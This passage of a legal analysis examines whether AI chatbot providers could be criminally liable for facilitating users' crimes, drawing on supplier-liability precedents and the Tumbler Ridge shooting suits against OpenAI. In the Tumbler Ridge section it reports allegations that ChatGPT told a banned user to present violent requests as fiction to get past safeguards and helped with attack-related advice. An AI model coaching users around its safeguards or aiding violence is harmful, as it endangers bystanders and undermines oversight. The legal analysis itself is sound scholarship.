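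The lower courts disagreed about the figures as well as the law. Shimada (2012), in *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case*, reports that the trial court found that more than 90 per cent of the files exchanged with file-sharing programs were subject to copyright. The trial court convicted Kaneko and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court put the share of Winny's use that infringed copyright at about 40 per cent, and acquitted him because he had not recommended the program solely or mainly for infringement.

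In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), four of the five justices upheld the acquittal but rejected the High Court's requirement of a recommendation. They set out two ways in which the provider of such a program can be guilty:

- The provider recognises and accepts a specific and immediate risk that somebody will use the program to infringe copyright, and somebody does so.
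- It is highly probable that a wide range of the people who obtain the program will use it to infringe, "to a level where their use cannot be tolerated as exceptional". The provider recognises and accepts this, and somebody does infringe.

A general possibility of misuse is not enough for criminal liability, even if the provider knows of it and the misuse occurs. The justices worried that a broader rule would discourage people from developing software.

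Kaneko clearly had no specific and immediate infringement in mind, so the case depended on the wider group of users. The justices presumed that at least about 40 per cent of the files on the network were copyrighted works exchanged without permission. That share, the program's features and its unrestricted release made it objectively highly probable that infringement would be more than exceptional. However, the justices were not satisfied that Kaneko had realised this. He knew that a growing number of people were infringing, had read magazine articles recommending Winny as a way to avoid arrest, and had downloaded many files himself. But there were no accurate figures at the time, he was mainly interested in whether the technology would work, and he had always warned users not to exchange illegal files.

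Justice Otani dissented on what Kaneko believed. He cited a survey of 1.2 million file records, about 40 per cent of which were plain copies of commercial works. A second survey covered about 20,000 records. Roughly half were copyrighted videos, music and games, and about 90 per cent of those were unauthorised, or some 45 per cent of the total. He also thought Kaneko's warnings counted against him, since people warn against dangers they have noticed. AI companies, whose terms of use typically forbid fraud and hacking, should expect prosecutors to make the same argument.

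These figures count files, but the test concerns people, and a few enthusiasts may upload most of the pirated films. Otani openly accepted files as a proxy for people, and the majority used the same proxy without much comment. With a chatbot, counting conversations could greatly overstate or understate the share of users who offend, because one fraudster may hold thousands of conversations and a poisoner may need only one.

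The Japanese test depends on the share of users who will offend. A hundred offenders among 100 million users are exceptional, so the provider of a mainstream chatbot would not be an accessory merely because it expects a few users to offend. But the test does not seem to require that most users offend, as 40 per cent of the files was enough for the objective part. An AI company that hosts its own model would find it harder to win as Kaneko did, because it has the conversations on its computers and can estimate how many are criminal. Kaneko ran no central server through which the files passed and had no reliable statistics. The developer of an open-weight model is closer to his position.

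### How a product's design changes the belief

If a provider knows that more than half of its users are planning crimes, it has reason to believe that any one of them probably is, even if it knows nothing else about him. Suppose two companies each have 6,000 users who are planning frauds. One runs a popular assistant with 100 million users, so the fraudsters make up 0.006 per cent of the total. The other sells a model without safeguards to 10,000 subscribers, so they make up 60 per cent. Only the second company has reason to believe, without further information, that any given user is probably a fraudster.

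The smaller company would still have a defence in New York if its managers did not know the figure. If they had seen it, the argument that they had nobody in mind would be weak, because they would have held the required belief about every subscriber they served.

The way a provider divides up its products can raise the share of a product's users who are likely to offend. If it removes the safeguards from its main model, most users will still be writing essays and computer programs. If it keeps those safeguards but sells a separate version that will write phishing emails, that version will attract different customers. Some will be security firms testing their clients' staff, but without a check on who signs up, criminals may outnumber them. Checking customers' identities and reasons can keep the share of criminals low, though it also gives the provider more information about any customer whose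 explanation is implausible.

Just Security describes two American prosecutions in which the makeup of the company's customers mattered, though the question in both was intent. Backpage, a classified advertising site, had a business built largely on prostitution advertisements. Its staff edited the advertisements to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on rewriting them. Several of its executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx, by contrast, carried packages for online pharmacies on the same terms as for everyone else, and the pharmacies were a small part of its business. Prosecutors accused FedEx of continuing to serve particular pharmacies after officials had warned it about them, but dropped the case four days into the trial. Under a facilitation statute, those warnings might have mattered more than the pharmacies' small share of FedEx's business.

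Even when the base rate of offending is very low, a provider can come to believe that a particular user will offend if its product lets it learn about individual users. It has little chance to form such a belief if the service requires no account and does not retain conversations. If the service keeps a history for each account, staff may be able to connect a question about alarms on Monday with a floor plan on Thursday. They may still have no reason to look, and nobody forms a belief about a record's contents just because the record exists. A belief about the user can form once software flags the account and a person reads the conversation. If the starting odds are one in a million, though, the evidence would have to raise them by a factor of about a million before that person could think a crime probable.

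A provider that sells other businesses access to its model may believe that a particular business is committing a crime, even if it knows nothing about the people who use that business's product. The provider knows which business is paying and may see what kind of work the model does for it. If nearly all the requests are for letters from nonexistent banks, the provider may well believe that the business is committing fraud.

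## Whose belief counts when the provider is a company

The employee who read the ransomware conversation and let it continue may have believed an attack was probable, but a prosecutor would usually want to convict the company as well. New York treats a corporation as a person that can commit crimes, and it has rejected the argument that a company cannot steal because it cannot intend to (see the chapter *As Applied In New York And Other Jurisdictions*). It is harder to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. Legislators and judges developed their rules for businesses in which people opened the letters and took the calls, whereas at an AI provider, software may examine millions of conversations that no employee sees.

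### Any employee, or only a senior one

In New York, whose belief counts depends on how serious the offence is. Section 20.20 of the Penal Law (New York State Senate, *Criminal liability of corporations*, 2023) makes a company guilty of a misdemeanour if any "agent" commits it within the scope of the job and on the company's behalf. Agents include employees and anyone else with authority to act for the company, so a contractor who reviews chats would probably be one. For most felonies, the board or a "high managerial agent" must have committed, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the conduct. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with comparable authority over company policy or managing staff.

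Basic facilitation is a misdemeanour, so even a newly hired reviewer could make an AI company guilty of it, much as one agent's dealings were enough for Mejia Real Estate to stand trial. Facilitating a murder is a felony, and the reviewer's belief would not be enough unless somebody senior was also involved. The ordinary maximum fine for a company convicted of a class A misdemeanour is only $5,000, or double what it gained from the offence, so the conviction would probably hurt a large provider more than the sentence.

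Federal courts apply the broader rule to felonies too. Since the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates in 1909, a company has been liable for a crime that any employee commits while doing their job and intending at least partly to benefit the company. Federal law has no general facilitation offence, but if Congress copied New York's, a company could be convicted of the gravest version based on what a junior reviewer believed.

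English law originally held a company guilty of most crimes that require a state of mind only through its "directing mind and will", which usually meant its directors. In 1971 Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price because a shop manager was too junior to count as the company. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule for fraud, money laundering and other economic crimes. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, a substantial part of the business. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in 2025, extends this to all crimes. The head of an AI company's investigations team might well qualify as a senior manager, but an ordinary reviewer would not.

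### Adding up what different employees knew

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to establish the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals as required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court in Boston approved the instruction and upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, and that a bank should not escape liability by doing so.

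Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein attacked this theory in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997). They argued that judges and commentators had read far too much into a case about a bank that avoided learning what it should have known. The appeals court in that case had indeed found separate evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In a 2010 civil fraud case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge by adding together what innocent employees knew.

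The theory fits facilitation even less well, because beliefs about probability cannot be added together the way facts can. Suppose one reviewer has seen a user's questions about alarms, another has seen a floor plan of a warehouse, and a third knows that the user recently lost his job there. Together these facts might make a burglary probable, but if each reviewer thinks the chance is 10 per cent, nobody at the company believes that a burglary is probable.

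New York's Penal Law defines "conduct" as an act or omission together with "its accompanying mental state". Section 20.20 makes the company answerable for an agent's conduct, which suggests that the same agent must have both given the help and held the belief. A prosecutor who combined one employee's act with another's belief would be asking the court to convict the company of an offence that no single agent had committed.

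### When software notices and no person does

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he intends to shoot his former manager and asks which entrance to the office has the fewest guards. The chatbot answers. A classifier, software that scores conversations for signs of misuse, gives this one 0.93 out of 1 and puts it in a queue, but nobody reviews it before the shooting.

Under section 20.20, the classifier's score, however high, does not give the company a guilty belief, because an agent must be a director, officer, employee or other *person*. Managers who left the queue unread because they feared what was in it would be closer to wilful blindness, but they would still need to have thought something about this particular user.

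Suppose a junior reviewer reads the conversation, thinks the plan is probably real and clears the flag anyway. The next day the user returns and the model gives him more advice. The reviewer's belief is enough for the misdemeanour, but it is less clear what the reviewer did to help. The model supplied the advice, and failing to intervene counts as an omission only if the law imposes a duty to act. The prosecutor would have to argue that clearing the flag was the act that gave the user his opportunity. That argument is strong if the company had suspended the account and the reviewer restored it, but weak if the reviewer could only recommend action and did so.

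The prosecutor has a much stronger case if a manager reads the reviewer's recommendation to close the account, agrees that the user is probably planning a murder, and decides to keep serving him. The same person then held the belief and made the decision, and may well be senior enough for the company to be liable for the felony. The manager's best defence would be that he or she honestly disagreed with the reviewer, because a manager who thought the threat was empty did not believe a murder was probable.

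Many current models produce working notes before they reply. A model might write in its notes that the user appears to be planning a shooting, and then answer his question. The suspicion and the help would then come from the same source at the same moment, unlike when a classifier produces the flag. But the model is not a person either, and if no employee reads the notes, the company has no belief under New York law.

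Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, thinks that rules like these let companies shed liability by automating. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he drew on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that if a notebook does for a man with memory loss what memory does for other people, its contents are part of his mind. Diamantis proposed that the law treat a company's software similarly when it does work that an employee's thinking used to do.

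His *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes a rule that would be easier to apply. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it, and should then be liable as though the algorithm were a human employee. A chatbot provider controls and profits from both its model and its classifier. A developer that has published a model's weights has little control over the copies other people run, so it would probably not be liable for what those copies do.

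The objection is that a classifier's score is not a belief. A score of 0.93 usually measures how closely a conversation resembles examples that people have labelled as violations. It need not mean a 93 per cent chance of a violation, and a violation need not be a crime, since it may be a gory short story. Companies may also set the score that triggers human review according to how many conversations their staff can read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that people assess flagged conversations because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

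Diamantis could answer that whether the score counts as the company's belief depends on how the company uses it. If a provider automatically closes every account that software rates as a likely attacker, it treats the rating as good enough to act on. If it then exempts its largest customers, the same rating should arguably still count when it flags one of them. A score that only puts a chat in a queue is weaker evidence of what the company believes, because nobody there has read the chat yet.

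The model's notes state the suspicion in words, which makes them look more like a belief. But they are less stable than most people's beliefs, since the same conversation can produce notes about a planned murder in one run and a thriller plot in the next. Diamantis's employment rule does not remove this difficulty, because a court that treated the model as an employee would still have to decide whether the model believed anything.

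### What OpenAI saw in the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Plaintiffs suing the company allege that the flag was for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence scenarios, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The Next Web (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, reported that employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others".

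OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police, and the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI had hardly banned Van Rootselaar at all. Futurism quotes their allegation that the shooter "simply followed OpenAI's own instructions" for creating a new account.

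On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. She also wounded 27 people.

The fullest account of the second set of conversations is in an amended complaint that the plaintiffs filed on 8 December, which the Associated Press described in ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that OpenAI had deactivated her earlier account for violent content, and ChatGPT advised her to present violent requests as fiction. It also allegedly helped her fix the springs of a 3D-printed 35-round magazine that she apparently used in the attack. On the day of the attack, in a chat titled "School Shooting Timing", it allegedly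 told her that attackers choose busy class periods because crowding increases casualties.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help in its motion to dismiss. OpenAI also argued that her use fell by more than 90 per cent after she complained about the newer versions and wrote that she would switch to another AI model. More than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff, according to the motion as reported in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Those totals suggest that the safeguards often worked, but one useful answer about a magazine could still count as aid.

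Victims and their families filed seven suits in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more in September. They accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province filed its own suit in California. OpenAI says it had no duty to warn the police. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the conversations sealed, and a hearing on the motion to dismiss is scheduled for 11 February 2027. These are civil claims, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

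Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. By then OpenAI had changed its rules so that staff can refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wanted more and asked Altman to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

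### Belief in June, help afterwards

Before June 2025, the model may have given Van Rootselaar useful advice, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have been reading his conversations. Once reviewers had read them, at least some probably had the belief that a law like New York's would have required. A person who sees an imminent risk of serious harm and wants to call the police likely thinks a crime is more than a remote possibility.

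The leaders who turned down the referral are harder to judge. A manager could have thought that Van Rootselaar probably meant to attack somebody eventually and still have found that the case fell below the "credible and imminent" threshold, and New York's offence does not require the crime to be imminent. O'Leary's letter does not settle whether anyone thought so. The answer might not matter for the misdemeanour, since one reviewer's belief could be enough, but it would matter for facilitating murder.

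Even so, closing the account is a strong defense. The employees who were most alarmed gave Van Rootselaar no help, and the company stopped serving her because of what they found. Not calling the police is not facilitation either, unless a law required the call, because silence does not provide the means for a shooting. If the model kept answering her while staff debated what to do, the prosecutor's best case would rest on those hours or days, but the prosecutor would have to show that an answer given then aided an attack eight months later.

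Much of the specific help alleged in the complaint came later, through the second account. The reviewers may still have thought that Van Rootselaar was dangerous, but the statute requires a belief that one *is rendering aid* to such a person, and they had reason to think that their company no longer was. The plaintiffs' claim about OpenAI's instructions is important here because if the manager who approved the ban knew that banned users routinely came back, and expected this one to, he might have believed that the company would probably go on helping her. Showing that would take evidence about this manager and this user, not just evidence that OpenAI had a poor system for keeping banned users out.

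If the complaint is accurate, only the software clearly had both grounds for suspicion and a part in helping Van Rootselaar. She told the model why she had lost her earlier account, and it went on to help her. An employee who heard that and then repaired her magazine would face serious legal risk. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave advice and agreed not to call the police. A court could consider whether OpenAI had a comparable state of mind through ChatGPT under Diamantis's rule but not under section 20.20, so on the facts now public, a facilitation charge over the second account would probably fail.

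### What an executive would have to have done

Executives do not automatically share the company's guilt. Under section 20.25 of New York's Penal Law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Criminal liability of an individual for corporate conduct*, a person who performs a crime on a company's behalf, or causes it to be performed, is as liable as if he had acted for himself. An executive is therefore guilty only if he played a part in the offence and held the belief himself. A reviewer's belief might be enough to convict the company of the misdemeanour but not its chief executive.

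Federal food and drug law is harsher. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had got into a warehouse in Baltimore. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and had failed to do so. He paid $250 in fines. That approach suits offences that require no guilty state of mind, but a court could not apply it to facilitation without dropping the belief that defines the offence.

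The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse particular executives. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or somebody under him overruled the safety team, and that Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. OpenAI also denies that Altman was involved. Even if the plaintiffs are right about who decided, the decision was whether to call the police about an account that the company was closing. An executive who had read the file and ordered staff to keep the account open would face a far greater risk of criminal liability.

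Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has said that his office is examining how much executives knew about the crimes and how involved they were in the chatbot's behaviour. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, he also asked what "designs" and what "intentionality" lay behind it. Evidence about design could show that an executive expected some users to turn violent and accepted weak safeguards, but not that the executive had ever heard of the gunman. Uthmeier conceded that a company cannot go to prison and proposed new corporate penalties instead, including heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and possibly a suspension of business in the state.

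## How sales and service records have proved suppliers' beliefs before

Prosecutors seldom find an internal memo saying that a customer is a criminal. In cases against earlier kinds of supplier, they relied mostly on orders, price lists and delivery records, and asked courts to infer the supplier's beliefs from them. Many of these suppliers were charged with conspiracy, which required proof that the supplier knew about the crime and meant to further it. Facilitation requires less on both points, so some suppliers who avoided a conspiracy conviction would have had a weaker defence under a law like New York's.

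### Sugar for illegal stills

In 1937 and 1938, moonshiners set up 22 illegal stills within fifty miles of Utica, New York. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) describes their suppliers' sales. Joseph Falcone, a sugar dealer, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags in about six months and sold them to three grocery wholesalers, who supplied the distillers. Alberico, a partner in one of those firms, bought over half a million pounds in the first three months of 1937, when five or six stills were running. He bought very little after officials raided the stills in April, but his purchases rose again when distilling resumed in September.

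This pattern is better evidence than a large total, because a wholesaler might sell a lot of sugar to bakeries, but bakeries don't stop buying it when officials raid a still. Judge Learned Hand assumed the records were enough to put Falcone on notice of where his sugar went. He still reversed the suppliers' conspiracy convictions, because a seller of innocent goods does not join a buyer's crime merely by knowing about it. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed his decision in *United States v. Falcone* (1940) on the narrower ground that no evidence showed the sellers knew the distillers were conspiring with one another.

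The evidence about particular customers was stronger against some suppliers than others. Part of the case against Falcone's brother Salvatore was that he had visited a restaurant where some of the distillers ate, once to collect money for the Red Cross. Alberico had sold sugar and cans directly to a distiller named Morreale, and a witness heard him refuse Morreale credit because "your business is too risky". For a facilitation charge, that remark would be stronger evidence than the sugar figures, because it shows what Alberico thought of one buyer. Joseph Falcone sold only to wholesalers and might never have thought about any particular distiller. An AI company that sells other businesses access to its models is in much the same position.

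### One doctor's morphine

Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. Witnesses testified that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets. By weight, that was roughly 180 times the normal rate, and in the last six months of 1939 his rate was more than 300 times normal. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the company must have known Tate was selling the drug illegally, and upheld its conviction for conspiring with him.

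Justice Rutledge explained why sales figures proved more here than in *Falcone*. Anyone may buy sugar for many purposes, but the law restricted morphine, and a country doctor has a limited number of patients. Large orders and sudden increases that would only raise suspicion in sugar sales could prove that a morphine supplier knew of the buyer's illegal use. He compared sugar to hunting rifles and morphine to machine guns. A chatbot subscription is more like sugar, since anyone may buy one for many purposes.

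A narcotics agent named Bransky also warned the company when he visited its offices in August 1936, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *United States v. Direct Sales Co* (1942). He told the officers that a doctor who ordered half-grain tablets was usually supplying addicts. He also brought a list of 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences and found that 55 of them, or 27 per cent, were the company's customers.

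The Supreme Court thought this share disproportionate, since doctors could choose among more than 1,350 wholesalers. But it is the share of convicted doctors who bought from the company, which doesn't show how many of the company's customers were criminals. If the company had thousands of customers, the 55 convicted doctors would be a small minority. An AI company with most of the market will likewise have served most of the criminals who use chatbots, even if its safeguards are excellent.

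The company's next actions were more damaging. It agreed to sell no more than 1,000 half-grain tablets on one order form. In June 1939 Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on a single form, and the company sent him 1,000 and asked him to order the rest on another form. He ordered 6,000 tablets over the following thirty days, more than in any other thirty-day period. When officials asked the company to stop offering discounts on narcotics, it lowered its list prices instead. Because it had shown Tate how to get round the order limit after an official had explained the limit's purpose, the company could hardly say that it never thought about what he was doing.

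Narcotics brought in only about 15 per cent of the company's revenue, but having a mostly lawful business did not protect it. Rutledge wrote in a footnote, however, that other sellers might have "a fairly broad latitude of immunity" from conspiracy charges if they kept selling while strongly suspecting, or even knowing, that the buyer would misuse the goods, but did nothing to encourage the purchases. Denzer's commission wrote New York's facilitation statute to cover such suppliers.

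### Lauria's list of prostitutes

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a man who ran a telephone answering service was charged with conspiracy. Lauria admitted that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes and that he kept separate records on them, and he knew that one of them, Terry, paid for 500 calls a month. He told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." The California Court of Appeal held that this evidence proved he knew what the women used his service for, but not that he intended to further prostitution, and it upheld the dismissal of the charge.

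They reviewed the kinds of evidence that had persuaded earlier courts to infer intent from knowledge:

- An inflated price. An English landlord had charged a prostitute a grossly excessive rent for a room.
- A product with no lawful use. A California wire service had sold racing information that only illegal bookmakers needed.
- Sales to one buyer far beyond any lawful demand, as in *Direct Sales*.
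- A high share of criminal business. Prostitutes had placed almost all the advertisements in an English directory.

None of these applied to Lauria, who charged standard fees for an ordinary service. The judges also refused to infer anything from women receiving many calls at odd hours, because nurses and nightclub entertainers also get them.

The court treated these facts as evidence of intent, but they can also show what a supplier believed. A landlord who collects several times the normal rent probably has some idea why the tenant agrees to pay it. Someone who sells marked cards to casinos can tell from the product alone that the buyers probably plan to cheat.

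Lauria won partly because prostitution was a misdemeanour. The judges suggested that knowledge alone might be enough to convict an operator whose customers were using the service to extort ransom or distribute heroin. New York's basic facilitation offence also generally requires a felony, so it would not have covered Lauria. But if his customers had been heroin dealers, his separate records would have been close to ideal evidence for a prosecutor, because they identified the people he suspected.

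The California Court of Appeal decided *People v. Roy* (1967) on the same day. Theresa Roy, the operator of another answering service, advised a new customer, an undercover policewoman posing as a prostitute, to check her clients' references. The court would not have called this advice alone conspiracy, but Roy then put the policewoman in touch with a prostitute who had more clients than she needed, and the court reinstated the charge. Unlike the answering service, the introduction had no lawful purpose.

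### Cold medicine and "reasonable cause to believe"

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in ordinary cold medicine and an ingredient of methamphetamine. Under federal law, anyone who distributes it "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that somebody will make it into a drug faces up to twenty years in prison. *Shake and Bake* (Nemes, 2011) described how federal appeals courts had split over those words. The Eighth Circuit asked whether the seller should reasonably have understood what the buyer would do. The Tenth Circuit required the particular seller to have something "akin to actual knowledge", a stricter requirement than New York's for facilitation.

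Some cases were easy under either approach. In *United States v. Saffo* (2000), the defendant and her associates sold over 197 million pseudoephedrine tablets in a year, while the maker of Sudafed, a leading brand, sold 38 million caplets nationwide.

*United States v. Truong* (2005) was a much closer case. Truong worked at a petrol station shop and repeatedly sold thousands of pseudoephedrine pills to certain customers, after closing time, for cash, hidden in styrofoam cups. The Tenth Circuit reversed his conviction because he could have believed that the buyers were addicted to pseudoephedrine itself, or that he and they were only avoiding tax. His English was poor, and no evidence showed that anyone had warned him about methamphetamine. Even secretive bulk sales therefore did not prove that he believed the pills would be used to make it. New York's basic facilitation offence is less demanding,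 as the helper need only believe that the other person probably intends some crime.

Prosecutors often relied on red notices, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sent to shops to explain that criminals made methamphetamine from these medicines. Such a notice proves that a shopkeeper knew what the pills could be made into, but not what the shopkeeper believed about a particular customer. Under a law like New York's, prosecutors would also need evidence about that customer. A high price could be part of that evidence, because few people with a cold would pay far more than retail. Quimbee's *United States v. Muessig* describes a shop where a woman sold an undercover detective hundreds of pills at far more than their retail price.

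### How much cold medicine should a shop sell?

The government also tried to calculate how much of these medicines a convenience store could sell to people who were actually ill. The DEA cited one expert's estimate that stores in Tennessee and Georgia sold $15 to $60 worth of pseudoephedrine products a month. In the criminal case *US v. Brown* (2006), the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to similar expert testimony about normal sales at a convenience store and upheld methamphetamine-related convictions.

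The method did badly when the DEA tried to take away the licence of Novelty Distributors, an Indiana wholesaler. According to the DEA's decision in the Federal Register (2008), the government's expert divided American convenience stores' yearly sales of cough and cold remedies, $292 million, among 71,565 stores, which gave about $340 a month for each. He estimated that 8.36 per cent of this was ephedrine and that 52 per cent of ephedrine users took tablets. After a small adjustment, he put a store's expected sales of ephedrine tablets at $14.39 a month. Novelty's customers bought products, mostly ephedrine, worth an average of $640 a month at retail prices, about 44 times the expert's figure.

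Novelty's expert disputed almost every step. Many of the 71,565 stores sold no medicine, and twelve states had stopped convenience stores from selling ephedrine. At most, 34,709 stores could have carried it. Using that number would raise the estimate to only about $30, still far below $640. The 8.36 per cent figure was a more serious problem, because it came from a survey of 50,000 consumers that did not ask about any ephedrine product or about which medicines people bought at convenience stores. The DEA's deputy administrator agreed with the hearing judge that the evidence did not support the $14.39 figure.

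She revoked the licence anyway, partly because of Novelty's own records. About 120 stores had bought more than $2,000 worth a month, and one had bought over $7,300. Novelty had already become worried about that store's purchases and stopped selling it 100-count bottles, but the store remained its biggest customer for these medicines.

Comparing customers with each other avoids estimating national demand, but it shows only which customers are unusual. Some store will always be the largest buyer, and if most of the stores had been supplying drug makers, their purchases would have looked normal. The sales to the store that bought $7,300 worth were strong evidence because Novelty had singled out that store before the DEA did. Even so, this was a licensing dispute, so the government did not have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

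Records of individual shoppers were stronger evidence. One customer of a Tennessee store bought 1,344 capsules in a month, or more than 40 a day, when the instructions allowed six. That is suspicious even without a survey. However, the store kept that log, so it is better evidence of the store's beliefs than of Novelty's. People making illegal drugs also learned to send buyers to several shops for small, legal amounts, as Nemes describes, so that no single shop saw anything odd. A criminal can similarly divide a plan among several chatbots.

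### Opioid orders that nobody reported

Federal rules require opioid distributors to look for orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern and to report suspicious ones to the DEA. When federal prosecutors charged Rochester Drug Cooperative, a wholesaler in upstate New York, in 2019, they said that its system for finding such orders had flagged about 8,300 in roughly five years and that the company had reported four. Its yearly oxycodone sales had grown from 4.7 million tablets in 2012 to 42.2 million in 2016. The company agreed to pay $20 million and accept an outside monitor in return for a deferred prosecution. In 2022 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, of conspiring to distribute drugs and to defraud the government, and he received 27 months in prison.

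The 8,300 flags alone would not prove that anyone believed a pharmacy was breaking the law, and neither would a classifier's score. Prosecutors had better evidence in what employees wrote about particular pharmacies, including a comment that one was a DEA investigation in the making. The company's silence was also more damaging because it had a duty to report. A chatbot company with no such duty would break no rule by leaving most of its flags unreported, so a jury could infer less from its silence.

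### FedEx's warnings and Backpage's editors

In the abandoned criminal case against FedEx, prosecutors alleged that the DEA, another federal agency and Congress had warned the company about online pharmacies, as Just Security describes. Prosecutors also alleged that senior managers knew prescriptions based only on online questionnaires were invalid, and that FedEx kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning of their owners' arrests and convictions. UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury, and prosecutors dropped the charges partway through without explaining why.

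The judge, Charles Breyer, had asked to hear from two DEA agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. This makes the warnings weaker evidence of what FedEx believed. If officials know about a customer and do not object to the supplier serving it, the supplier may reasonably think that the officials are unsure about the customer too. Bransky, by contrast, had given Direct Sales names and figures and had asked it to change how it sold morphine. The FedEx case ended so early, though, that no court decided what the company believed about any pharmacy.

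In the Backpage case, by contrast, staff had edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they were for and kept lists of code words. Prosecutors also alleged that the company capped the number of alerts it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. A jury convicted three executives, but found one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, guilty of only one money-laundering count.

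An editor who removes only the words that reveal a crime must have understood the advertisement. Such an edit is much more direct evidence than a sales figure because it shows what one person thought about one customer's plan. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be an employee who helped a suspicious user reword a request to get it past the safeguards. ChatGPT's alleged advice to the Tumbler Ridge attacker to present violent requests as fiction is similar, except that no employee gave it.

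### Which inferences would work against an AI provider

If only a tiny share of a chatbot's users are criminals, some of this evidence remains useful and some does not.

- The criminal share of the whole business, which mattered in the Winny case, proves almost nothing about any one user.
- A single account's volume can still be revealing, but only where lawful need has a rough ceiling. There was one for a country doctor's morphine, but there is none for emails or computer code.
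- Price matters only if the provider charges more for help that criminals especially want, such as access without safeguards. An ordinary subscription fee suggests nothing.
- A general-purpose model has plenty of lawful uses, but a particular thing it produces may have none, such as a letter impersonating a named bank to collect its customers' passwords. Somebody at the company must have seen the request or the result before this can show what the company believed.
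- A specific warning about an account is useful evidence however many other users the company has. If an employee reads the warning, thinks it is probably right and keeps the account open, a prosecutor has much the same case as against Direct Sales, without having to prove that the company encouraged the customer.

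## What AI usage data could prove

Direct Sales had Dr Tate's order forms for morphine, but no written explanation from him of what it was for. An AI provider may have every word a customer typed, along with the results of any automated or staff review. A prosecutor can use those records to show what a user asked for and what the model supplied, but will find it much harder to show that anyone at the company thought the user was probably planning a crime.

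### What providers record, and for how long

A large chat service produces several kinds of usage data, none of which is enough on its own.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | What the user asked and what the model supplied | Whether any employee read it |
| Classifier score | That the conversation resembled known misuse | Whether anybody looked at the score |
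| Access log | Which employee opened the conversation, and when | What the employee thought of it |
| Review note or ban | What a reviewer decided | Whether the reviewer suspected a crime or only a breach of the rules |
| Link between accounts | That the company connected a new account with a banned user | Whether the same person was typing |
| Police referral | That somebody thought the danger worth reporting | Whether the model helped the user afterwards |

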